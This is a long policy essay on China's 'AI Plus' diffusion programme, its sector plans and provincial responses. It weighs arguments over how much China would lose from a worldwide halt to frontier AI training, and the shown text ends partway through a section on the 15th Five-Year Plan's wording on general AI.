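# China's AI Plus plan and what a halt to frontier AI training would cost it

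## The AI Plus plan and what a training halt means

AI Plus is China's national programme to use artificial intelligence across the economy, public services and government. The name, also written "AI+", refers to combining AI with a sector such as manufacturing, energy or health care. The programme has featured in the government's annual work report three years running, according to People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). Its central text is Document No. 11 of 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or "the Opinions" for short. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 21 August and released it on 26 August.

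The Opinions set targets for how widely people and organisations in China use AI, but none for how capable the best Chinese model should be. This matters to anyone weighing an international agreement on AI. If the world stopped training more capable models, China might lose very little, since existing models would go on working. How much it would lose depends on what counts as training and on how much of the plan needs models that nobody has built yet.

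### Training, inference and a factory

For example, in a plant that casts brake discs, a camera photographs every disc at the end of the line, and a computer checks the picture for cracks. The computer does this with a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer runs labelled pictures through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling.

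After that, the parameters stay fixed. On an ordinary day the plant uses the model only for inference, which means giving the model a picture and getting a verdict back.

Post-training lies between the two. If the plant's discs have a surface finish that the developer's pictures lacked, and the model rejects good parts as a result, the engineers can fine-tune it by training it a little further on a few thousand photographs of their own discs. Another kind of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the successful attempts. Developers use it to make general models better at reasoning, writing software and completing multi-step tasks. Post-training changes the model's parameters, so it is technically training, even when a factory does it on a single server.

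The difference in scale is enormous. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb puts training at about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the original training run comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of a company's own records takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, a millionth as much. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the compute behind the original run would pay for some 30 billion answers. (The model behind the plant's camera would normally be far smaller than this.)

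A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The crack detector is not one, but the plant might use a frontier model, or a general model somewhat behind the frontier, for other jobs, such as reading maintenance logs or writing code for the line's controllers. It might also buy an industry model, which a developer has trained or adapted for one sector, in this case metal casting. If the general model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters, the plant can keep a copy and run it for as long as its hardware lasts.

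Diffusion happens when the plant's competitors, and then firms in other industries, install similar systems and come to rely on them. This requires cameras, wiring, labelled images, and a manager willing to trust the results, but it doesn't necessarily require a new model.

A frontier training halt here means an agreed worldwide stop to training models more capable than those that exist. Existing models stay in use unless a proposal provides otherwise. After such a halt, the plant could keep inspecting discs with its camera, and the plant next door could still order the same system. The engineers could probably go on fine-tuning, though that depends on how the halt is drafted. A compute cap, which forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP, would allow such a small job. The plant would lose the next general model, which might have traced the cracks to a fault in the furnace and reset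 the line without an engineer. That loss is small if most of the money to be made from AI in casting comes from catching bad discs, but it could be large if the money comes from running the foundry.

The example is close to official policy. In January 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies posted a plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The plan promotes machine vision for quality inspection, small models for niche industrial settings, and "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with a Chinese model already installed. It also calls for service companies that fine-tune industry models for customers, and encourages local governments to hand out vouchers for compute and models. Most of this involves inference and post-training.

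### What the State Council ordered

The Opinions cover six fields. In science and technology, the State Council wants AI to speed up discovery and orders that large scientific models be developed. The industry field covers everything from product design to production and after-sales service, and it includes farming and the service trades. Consumption covers AI assistants and devices such as connected cars, AI phones, household robots and wearables. The field of people's livelihoods covers work, schooling, assisted diagnosis and elder care. Governance includes city management, government paperwork, disaster warning, policing and environmental monitoring. The sixth field, global cooperation, covers open-source AI, helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance.

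A halt would affect some of these fields more than others. A town hall can automate its forms with a model it already has, while a chemistry institute may need a scientific model that does not yet exist. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that science likely comes first among the six because China's leaders think it has the most promising uses. He says he does not know what holds AI-driven science back. Policy can remove the obstacle if it is university rules or access to computers, but a halt would leave it in place if it is the capability of the models.

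The targets come in three steps:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents is to exceed 70%. Smart terminals are devices of the kind listed under consumption; agents are programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision.
- By 2030, the rate is to exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of China's growth.
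- By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

The State Council left the penetration rate undefined, and Sheehan found that even Chinese readers with legal and policy backgrounds disagreed about what it covers. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to reach and serve to show officials how much the leadership cares. That seems right, and it means that nobody can measure China's loss from a halt by how far the country falls short of the 90% target.

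After the six fields, the State Council lists eight numbered clauses of supporting measures, two of which bear directly on training. Clause 7, on model capability, backs basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training and inference, better handling of complex tasks, and systems for evaluating models. Clause 9, on computing power, provides for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", along with a national network to share computing capacity. The usual reason to link so many chips tightly together is to train a very large model, though clusters of that size can also serve inference for millions of users.

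The other six clauses cover data; pilot sites and tolerance for failed trials; open-source projects; skilled people; finance and law; and security. Most would matter just as much under a halt. Pilot sites and datasets might matter more, because firms would have to get improvements from existing models.

Frontier development gets two clauses out of eight, with no figures attached, which is thin treatment in a document of this rank. Sheehan points out that the text does not cite artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the driver of the changes it describes, although the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, does mention AGI. He allows that the public stress on applications could hide a quieter AGI programme, but thinks it more likely that the Party is putting scarce money, chips and talent where it says it is. An official who wants to fund a large training run can still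 find authority for it in clauses 7 and 9.

### Call and response

The Opinions contain almost none of the budgets, deadlines and named duties usually found in legislation. They name the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, as coordinator, and tell every region and department to adapt the programme to local conditions. Sheehan calls this approach "call-and-response". The central leadership declares a technology a priority, and ministries, provinces, cities, universities and firms respond with what they can offer. Officials who respond energetically can expect better appraisals and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies and an early place in a growing market.

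Sheehan's examples come from the response to an earlier call, the 2017 national AI plan. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful individually but can still pay off together when the technology is useful in enough places.

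AI Plus is named after Internet Plus, a similar campaign that began in 2015. Sheehan, who watched that campaign as a journalist in China, credits it with producing a wave of new internet companies and making businesses more productive and government more efficient. He concedes that nobody can fully separate the effect of such a policy from growth that would have happened anyway, and that officials sometimes claim credit for that growth.

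He doubts that the method will work as well this time, for three reasons. First, local governments are short of cash. Land sales have slumped, and he cites figures from Rhodium Group, a research firm, showing fiscal revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% or so in 2025. Second, private investors have pulled back, from 974 AI deals worth about $25 billion in 2021 to 510 deals worth $8.6 billion in 2024. Third, adopting AI is harder than joining Internet Plus was. A restaurant could join by signing up to a platform that took its orders and payments, but a foundry that wants to use AI in production has to rebuild part of its process, and needs either its own skilled engineers or a specialist firm to do this.

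Sheehan also gives reasons for optimism. The richest cities, where most of the AI companies are, still have money. The Opinions give officials political cover to experiment without requiring any spending, and may encourage courts to let developers train on copyrighted material. On balance, he leans towards pessimism. His investment figures end in early September 2025, so they cannot show how investors responded to the Opinions.

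Sheehan's three obstacles do not include a shortage of capable models. The bottleneck today is money and labour, and a city without money for pilot projects will still lack it whether or not a laboratory finishes a larger training run. But Sheehan also lists what could make diffusion succeed despite the obstacles, and one item is technical innovation that makes AI much easier and cheaper to integrate. Better models could provide this if a later generation could do some of the integration work that now takes a specialist firm months.

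### The response so far

Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) responded to Document No. 11 within a week. Its notice of 1 September 2025, *关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025), cited the document in its opening line and invited bids for funding from 3 September. The commission wanted at least 200 demonstration projects, 100 technical breakthroughs and 10 shared service platforms by the end of 2027. The list of fundable projects follows the six fields closely.

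The commission also went well beyond spreading the use of AI. Under the heading of model capability, it offered support for language models with trillions of parameters, large-scale reinforcement learning, and key technologies of a new generation of general AI. So the call to spread AI led, in less than a week, to public money for the kind of training that a halt might forbid.

The same commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) and two other city bodies issued *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025) on 11 August, two weeks before the State Council released the Opinions. That plan already aimed to bring AI into 3,000 of the city's manufacturers within three years, so Shanghai would have been doing much of this without the Opinions.

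By July 2026 Shanghai had set maximum amounts for its support to factories. Under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), a manufacturer that uses another company's large model, or installs one on its own premises, can claim up to 5 million yuan. A maker of AI-based industrial software, such as defect detection, can get up to 10 million. The limit for renting computing power to develop and apply industrial models and agents is 40 million. These limits don't show how much the city has paid out, but the highest is for the activity that includes building models. Other provinces have their own plans. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Action Plan for Developing “AI+” Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued* (2026) describes one for industrial software that runs to 2028.

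The ministries responded with plans for individual sectors. The NDRC and National Energy Administration issued the first, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), thirteen days after the release of the Opinions. The manufacturing plan followed in January 2026, together with a work plan on factory networks that Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026) summarised. MIIT issued a telecoms plan on 12 June 2026. China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* describes it as turning the State Council's broad agenda into sector targets and funding channels, a description that fits the whole series. A plan for the software industry came out in September, and 每日经济新闻's *工信部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026) details its targets.

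| Sector | Published | Main targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8 September 2025 | By 2027: five or more specialised large models in deep use, ten or more demonstration projects, 100 typical applications explored, 100 technical standards | NDRC and National Energy Administration |
| Manufacturing | 7 January 2026 | By 2027: three to five general-purpose large models in deep use, industry models for every sector, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical applications, 1,000 benchmark enterprises | MIIT |
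| Industrial internet | January 2026 | By 2028: network upgrades at 50,000 or more enterprises, datasets in 20 key industries | Xinhua |
| Software | September 2026 | By 2028: AI coding tools and platforms in use at 20,000 firms, 100 AI upgrade projects, 100 benchmark agent applications, five or more open-source projects | 每日经济新闻 |

Nearly all of these targets count things in use. The general-purpose models that MIIT wants in factories by 2027 can be models that exist now, and developers can adapt them to make industry models. Ministries could therefore report success on almost every line of the table without a new frontier model. But a poor agent counts the same as a good one, so a halt could leave the totals unchanged and still make the systems they count less useful than they would otherwise have been.

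The effects of a halt would probably show first in software. A crack detector does one narrow job and can be good enough at it, but a coding tool or an agent depends much more on the strength of the underlying general model. A firm that uses one benefits each time that model improves. The plan also has a wide reach. The 20,000 firms are those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan from their main business, according to *中国日均词元调用量破500万亿 应用将覆盖2万企业* in Singapore's 联合早报.

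MIIT had released the software plan by the morning of 11 September 2026, when 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) reported it, citing the ministry's WeChat account. Xinhua covered the plan the same day, and an MIIT official presented it at a press conference. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), published more than five weeks later on 20 October, wrongly says the ministry unveiled it "today". The error probably comes from an article by a Science and Technology Daily reporter, 崔 (2026), *人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发*, which a national broadcaster's website posted on the morning of 20 October and which describes the plan only as "recently" issued.

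Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) shows that Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on AI Plus on Friday 16 October, not Monday 19 October, the date ChinaTechNews also gets wrong. The ministers heard a progress report on AI Plus and called for using China's broad industrial base, its many settings for applying AI and its engineering strength to "drive technological innovation through practical applications". A week earlier, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had ordered full implementation of AI Plus as part of a wider document on productivity, according to *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (张, 2026).

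Zhang asked Pan Helin, an economist who sits on an MIIT expert committee, which uses of AI should come first. He named advanced manufacturing, specifically quality inspection, predictive maintenance, production scheduling and energy saving. He thinks China should not get absorbed in pure theory or in a race for ever larger models. On that view, China would lose little from a halt to frontier training, because the programme is mainly about factories like the brake-disc plant, and frontier laboratories distract from that work.

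The State Council has not gone that far. At an earlier meeting on AI, on 29 June 2026, it called for deeper work on AI Plus and faster construction of very large computing clusters. It also promised support for companies doing basic research and "frontier exploration", the Hong Kong journalist 吳 reported from Xinhua's account in *李強主持召開國務院常務會議 聽取AI發展情況匯報 研究外貿形勢*. Li's government favours wide use, but even in October, when applications dominated, the ministers kept technical breakthroughs and new algorithms on the list.

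## The case that China would lose little

Pan's preference for factories over ever larger models is one part of a longer argument, which runs as follows:

1. The gains that AI Plus seeks come from using AI, not from owning the best model.
2. Existing models can already do far more than people use them for.
3. A frontier training halt leaves those models running.
4. China trails at the frontier, so a halt takes less from China than from the leader, the United States.

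Therefore, China's loss from a halt would be small.

The argument in this form combines premises from writers who were mostly addressing other questions, such as who will win the AI race, so the conclusion should not be attributed to them.

### Gains from use

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, divides the race into three layers: compute (the chips in data centres), models (what companies train on those chips) and applications (what people use the models for). Alexander puts America far ahead on compute, and ahead on models too, because a model's quality depends mainly on the compute behind it. He expects China to do best in applications, especially those involving hardware. China already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing, and its government can override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property.

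From this he reconstructs a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up with American chip production. In the meantime it would accept somewhat weaker models, use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to hold the lag to a year or two, and push applications as hard as it can. China would come out ahead if its older models helped to run factories, schools and drones while the better American ones mostly answered questions from a data centre.

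Alexander says his picture of the race comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is an outsider's reading of Chinese strategy and weak evidence of what Beijing has decided. He was also making a different argument, that American safety rules would not lose America the race because they would add only 1% or 2% to training costs.

The historical case for prioritising adoption comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which many industries can adopt. Borràs (2025), a researcher at the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, summarises his finding in *Open models and practical diffusion*: the country that gained most influence from such a technology was the one that spread it through its economy, rather than the one that invented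 it, and the results usually took ten or twenty years to appear. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States put machine tools to work across far more industries and pulled ahead. Adoption was slow to produce results because a factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until he had rearranged his machines and retrained his workers, and each industry had to work out these changes for itself. Ding told the South China Morning Post that diffusion will also decide whether China or the United States prevails in AI.

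Other writers add that China is unusually good at this kind of work. Borràs applies an idea from Keyu Jin, an economist at the London School of Economics, to AI Plus. In his paraphrase, she holds that China has concentrated in recent decades less on breakthroughs, or going "from 0 to 1", than on scaling up existing technologies and bringing them to market, or going "from 1 to n". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Keyu Jin*, she describes young Chinese founders who may not dream of changing the world but who see a billion consumers, plenty of engineers and the chance to move fast. She also describes waste. Local governments copy one another so much that 80 cities have backed electric cars, and much of the capital goes into firms that fail. On balance, she thinks the results have justified the waste.

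Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes a similar case in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. He thinks China is weak at original breakthroughs but strong at taking a technology "from 1 to 10". He therefore thinks the state should spend less on basic research and more on creating demand, by opening up hospitals, schools, transport and the state-owned energy and telecoms companies to AI products.

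Ding's theory is the best support for the first premise, but he doubts that it favours China. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he argued that China looks far from being a science and technology superpower once one measures its capacity for diffusion. In an essay for China Leadership Monitor, he described an "AI implementation gap" between new advances and their widespread adoption.

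A recent example from Guangxi, in southern China, supports the optimists better. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. The company's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. The case comes from a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises. They call China's approach "diffusion-forward" and think it could amplify the country's existing strength in making physical goods quickly and in quantity. The production figure doesn't measure how much useful work the robots do.

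There is also an economic reason to expect the gains to go to users. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them best. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, traces a similar idea to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in 2018 that after a breakthrough the important work passes from a few elite researchers to an "army of tinkerers". According to the essay, Beijing may have sincerely judged, on good grounds, where the benefits of AI will end up.

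China may also have had little choice but to emphasize applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to constraints on the industry as well as policy. Yutong Zhang, the president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, told a Davos panel in 2026 that her company never had "the luxury to just scale up the compute", according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. A country that cannot get enough chips will promote applications whether or not it thinks the frontier is valuable. On the same panel, Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said that the plan's silence on AGI and chips did not mean the government failed to understand their importance. (The Opinions do not mention AGI, but they do mention chips.) According to American Affairs, the central government has not yet settled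 on a single approach to AI.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns countries that use a technology while somebody else improves it. Countries that bought steam engines from Britain did not need to invent them, and they could buy better ones as engines kept improving for more than a century after James Watt's. If China alone gave up frontier training, it could keep learning from new models built elsewhere, and its loss might well be small. In a worldwide halt, there would be no better models to learn from. The first premise shows that China does not need to own the best model, but not how much China gains when the best model improves.

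### Models that keep running

China would lose less from a halt to frontier training if it still has a great deal to gain from the models it already has. *Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, rates China as behind in chips and machine-learning software frameworks, but the institute's analysts think Chinese models may well prove "good enough" for industry and for military and security work. Graylin uses the same phrase for what Chinese companies are already deploying on a large scale. His examples include ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million users a day, and small models from Alibaba's Qwen family that run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the previous year's frontier models.

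Business customers seem to want much the same. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said on the Geopolitechs panel that companies use models of many types and sizes for different purposes, and that Chinese customers care most about cost and return on investment. He also said the cost of using AI in China had been falling for a year and a half. A retailer that wants product photographs or better-aimed advertising has no obvious reason to wait for a system that can do everything.

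A halt could favour a skill China already has. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, described his compatriots as "experts at optimising within existing frameworks" who get as much as possible from very few chips, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He meant it as a criticism, since he thinks China lacks the appetite for risk that would produce the next framework. But if nobody were allowed to build that framework, skill at optimising would become more valuable.

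The third premise is true almost by definition, and China can rely on it particularly well because so many of its models are open-weight and no regulator could easily recall all the copies. Graylin counts over 700 million downloads of Qwen models and more than 180,000 models derived from them, and he reports that the developer Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue from installations on customers' own premises.

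The weak point is the phrase "good enough", because people choose tasks for AI according to what it can do at the time. A foundry manager uses a model to find cracks because it finds them reliably, and does not use it to run the furnace because it would fail. We should therefore expect existing models to suit existing tasks, and we can't infer much from this about the value of tasks nobody has tried. To assess the second premise, we need to know how many untried tasks existing models could do well, and how valuable those are compared with the tasks that only better models could do.

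Slow adoption is also weaker support than it looks, because a long lag between a model's release and its use postpones the loss from a halt without reducing it. Graylin cites reports that the US military planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old, because certifying a new one takes so long. An organisation with that lag might not notice a halt for 20 months, because it would still be adopting models released before the halt. After that, it would go without each new model from the date when it would otherwise have adopted it.

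### What the follower gives up

The fourth premise depends on how far behind China is, and estimates differ considerably. Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's total compute in 2025, which he converted into a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. He thought the lead in chips was growing, and cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling and 10 times as much with it.

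Comparisons of the models themselves give a smaller gap. Graylin puts it at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reports that the US lead in performance had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record, though the newspaper is state-owned and has an interest in the result. A percentage difference in test scores also can't be converted into months, let alone money.

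The gap also changes quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The article quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Public rankings may also overstate China's position, because American laboratories can afford parallel lines of research that they never disclose, a worry eWeek reports from a panel of Chinese AI leaders.

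The size of the gap between Chinese and American models affects how much China could still improve under a halt. If the agreement forbids only models more capable than any that exist, Chinese developers could keep training until they matched the best American model, though a strict compute cap might prevent this. Where the rules allow it, China would gain one or two years' worth of improvement on Alexander's figures, which would soften the loss substantially, but only a few months' worth on Graylin's. People who stress how nearly China has caught up therefore weaken the fourth premise, even though they tend to support the first two.

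China would also lose a benefit of being behind, since part of its progress has come from American work. Alexander writes that one country's advances soon spread to the other, or the other steals them. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Graylin doubts that this explains much of China's progress, since all laboratories distil and about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. To whatever extent it does, a halt in America would cut off a cheap source of improvement for China.

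A halt might spare China from falling further behind. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* raises the possibility that limits on compute and on the movement of researchers could leave the country permanently behind if rivals stop sharing their breakthroughs. Alexander writes in a footnote that America is at the stage of building AI, while China is still developing chips. A treaty that banned both from building AI would let China keep working on its chips, so its position relative to America would be stronger at the end of the treaty than at the beginning. He thinks a fair treaty would have to either wait five to ten years, restrict Chinese chip development or compensate the United States in some other way.

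By his own forecast, this holds only for a limited time. He expects China to compete seriously on compute from about 2035, and probably to have much more of it than America after that, because of its factories, energy supply and lower profit margins on chips. Yao thinks the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years. If either is right, a long enough halt would stop China just as it was about to take the lead, and the fourth premise would apply to the United States instead.

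### Relative and absolute loss

Even where the fourth premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise compares China's loss with America's and the conclusion is about the size of China's loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that new frontier models would raise output over the next decade by 10% in America and 6% in China. A halt would then help China gain on America, but it would also leave Chinese people almost 6% poorer than they would have been, which most governments would consider a disaster.

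Which loss matters depends on what Beijing wants. Huang argues that America aims to win, but that for China "not losing" would amount to a victory. He wants China to keep pace with each American generation of models without trying to overtake everywhere. A halt looks attractive for that aim, because the Americans would stop producing new generations, though Huang's essay is about how to compete and does not discuss a halt. The Opinions, by contrast, are meant to make AI a major source of growth by 2030. Chinese factories that missed out on better production systems would be no better off because American factories had missed out too.

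China's position behind the leader mostly affects whether its government would sign an agreement. It has little effect on how much China would lose under one, except that the loss would be smaller if Chinese developers were still allowed to catch up. The conclusion that China would lose little therefore depends mainly on the unused capacity of existing models.

### The overhang runs down

This unused capacity is a capability overhang, and every successful project under AI Plus uses some of it up. The simplest way to picture it is as a ceiling. Let M be the most that existing models could contribute to the economy and A(t) the amount that firms and public bodies have managed to put to use by year t. The gain from AI in that year is the smaller of the two:

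G(t) = min(M, A(t))

Suppose M is 100, current use is 20, and adoption adds 10 a year. Use reaches the ceiling after eight years. Until then a halt causes no loss, because better models would only have raised a ceiling that use had not yet reached. After that the gains stop growing, and the loss increases every year that further models would have raised the ceiling. These numbers are made up, and the real size of the overhang has to be estimated from evidence.

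The result also depends on the form of the equation. It assumes that better models don't help anyone until the old ones are fully used. If instead the gain is the quality of the models multiplied by the extent of their use, then

G(t) = q(t) × a(t)

and a halt starts to cost something as soon as the next model would have arrived. With quality improving by 10% a year, a country under a halt gets about a quarter less from AI after three years than it otherwise would, and a little over half less after eight. This holds even if just as many firms adopt AI in both cases. If better models would also have been easier to install, the loss is larger.

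The first equation fits the crack detector quite well, since most of the remaining gains would come from installing it in factories that do not have one yet, while the second fits coding tools and agents. The case for a small loss will therefore convince readers who think of AI Plus mainly as machine vision and paperwork, but probably not those who think of it mainly as agents.

Under either equation, the faster China adopts AI, the sooner it loses from a halt or the more it loses. If adoption takes the ten or twenty years Ding suggests, China could keep gaining from existing models for a long time. If his doubts about Chinese diffusion are right, it might have even longer, but only because it would be gaining so little from AI in the meantime. If the State Council somehow reached its target of 90% penetration by 2030, with agents doing serious work in most firms, much of the overhang could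 be gone within a few years.

The argument is therefore more persuasive for a halt of a few years than for a permanent one, and Graylin's own proposal is closer to a temporary halt. He compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is artificial superintelligence, which the United States is chasing by itself, and the hares are the practical uses of AI that China is collecting in factories, clinics and schools. He wants both countries to pursue the hares first and the stag together later, when they know better how to manage the danger. He doesn't call for a halt, but a temporary one would enforce that order. He also says that a hare feeds one hunter for a week while the stag feeds both for a month, which implies that China would lose little by postponing superintelligence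 but a great deal by giving it up permanently.

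## The case that China would lose much

Graylin's stag hunt assumes that China can leave the stag until later. Some analysts think Beijing is already hunting it, and that the Opinions are a poor guide to what China's leaders would give up in a halt. Even if Beijing wants only applications, a halt could set China back, because it may depend on a steady supply of American advances and the most ambitious parts of AI Plus may need models that nobody has built. Most of the people making these arguments, like those on the other side, were writing about the AI race rather than a worldwide halt.

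### Two pillars

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case that Beijing wants frontier AI for itself. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that Chinese policy rests on "two inseparable pillars". The first is breakthroughs in general models, which would free the Party-state from dependence on foreign technology. The second is diffusion, which brings growth and political legitimacy. He thinks people who call Chinese policy pragmatic or application-first have noticed only the second.

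He draws on eight years of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed general AI models and theory among its research subjects. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that scientists should explore uncharted parts of AI and aim for disruptive breakthroughs. The Beijing city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision expert who had returned from UCLA. In 2023 the city published measures to provide shared computing power and open training data, and to seek new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of general AI to support, including scientific intelligence and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a robot or another machine). That same month, after the developer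 DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

This record is strong evidence that China's government cares about more than factories, but weaker evidence about AI Plus. Johnson writes that the Opinions contain AGI-linked targets, but the text never mentions AGI. He infers the link from the State Council's interest in agents, large scientific models and "AI-native" companies, which organise their work around AI from the start.

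Johnson's evidence also doesn't fully support the word "inseparable." In his account, frontier AI provides self-reliance, while diffusion provides growth and legitimacy. A government can want both and would resent losing either, but that doesn't mean factories need frontier AI.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* also describes a "dual-track approach" that combines frontier models with diffusion, though nearly all its examples concern diffusion. Cities issue compute vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, which start-ups exchange for time in data centres. Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered up to 8 million yuan. Other vouchers help firms buy access to existing models. The institute notes that the compute vouchers can pay for a small specialised model or a start-up's inference, but not for training a large general-purpose model. In the conclusion,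 "dual-track" instead means central planning combined with provincial experiments. The paper therefore supports Johnson much less than the phrase suggests.

Chinese companies have been blunter than officials. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. According to The Guardian's *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* (2026), he predicted that ASI could produce "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers", and announced 380 billion yuan of spending on AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also expressed interest in AGI. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) held a summit called AGI-Next, with speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent.

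Wu's speech is weak evidence of what the Party-state now believes, though Johnson treats it as a sign of this. Wu predicted that large models would replace operating systems and run on clouds like Alibaba's. Irene Zhang, an editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, described this as a vision "directly based on Alibaba's business model", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, told The Guardian that China has research groups working towards AGI but that most of its AI companies are working on better applications. Still, Alibaba's 380 billion yuan is a large investment. If part of the expected return depends on more capable models, Alibaba would lose that part in a halt, less whatever it could earn by using the same data centres for inference.

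### Six characters in the Five-Year Plan

The closest thing to a national AGI goal is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which came five months after Johnson's paper. Its section on models and algorithms encourages innovation in agents, embodied intelligence, swarm intelligence and multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text. In the English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, that sentence ends "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The passage sets no date or measure of success for this, and it has none of the more prescriptive targets for model capability that Johnson had expected in the short run.

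The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general" or "for general use") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Translators disagree about what "general" describes. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI". She thinks the Chinese term refers to the range of jobs a tool can do, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress humanlike intelligence. In the same collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes the passage to mean exploring artificial general intelligence, and Business Standard's *Beyond AI* translates it the same way. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations as the English one.

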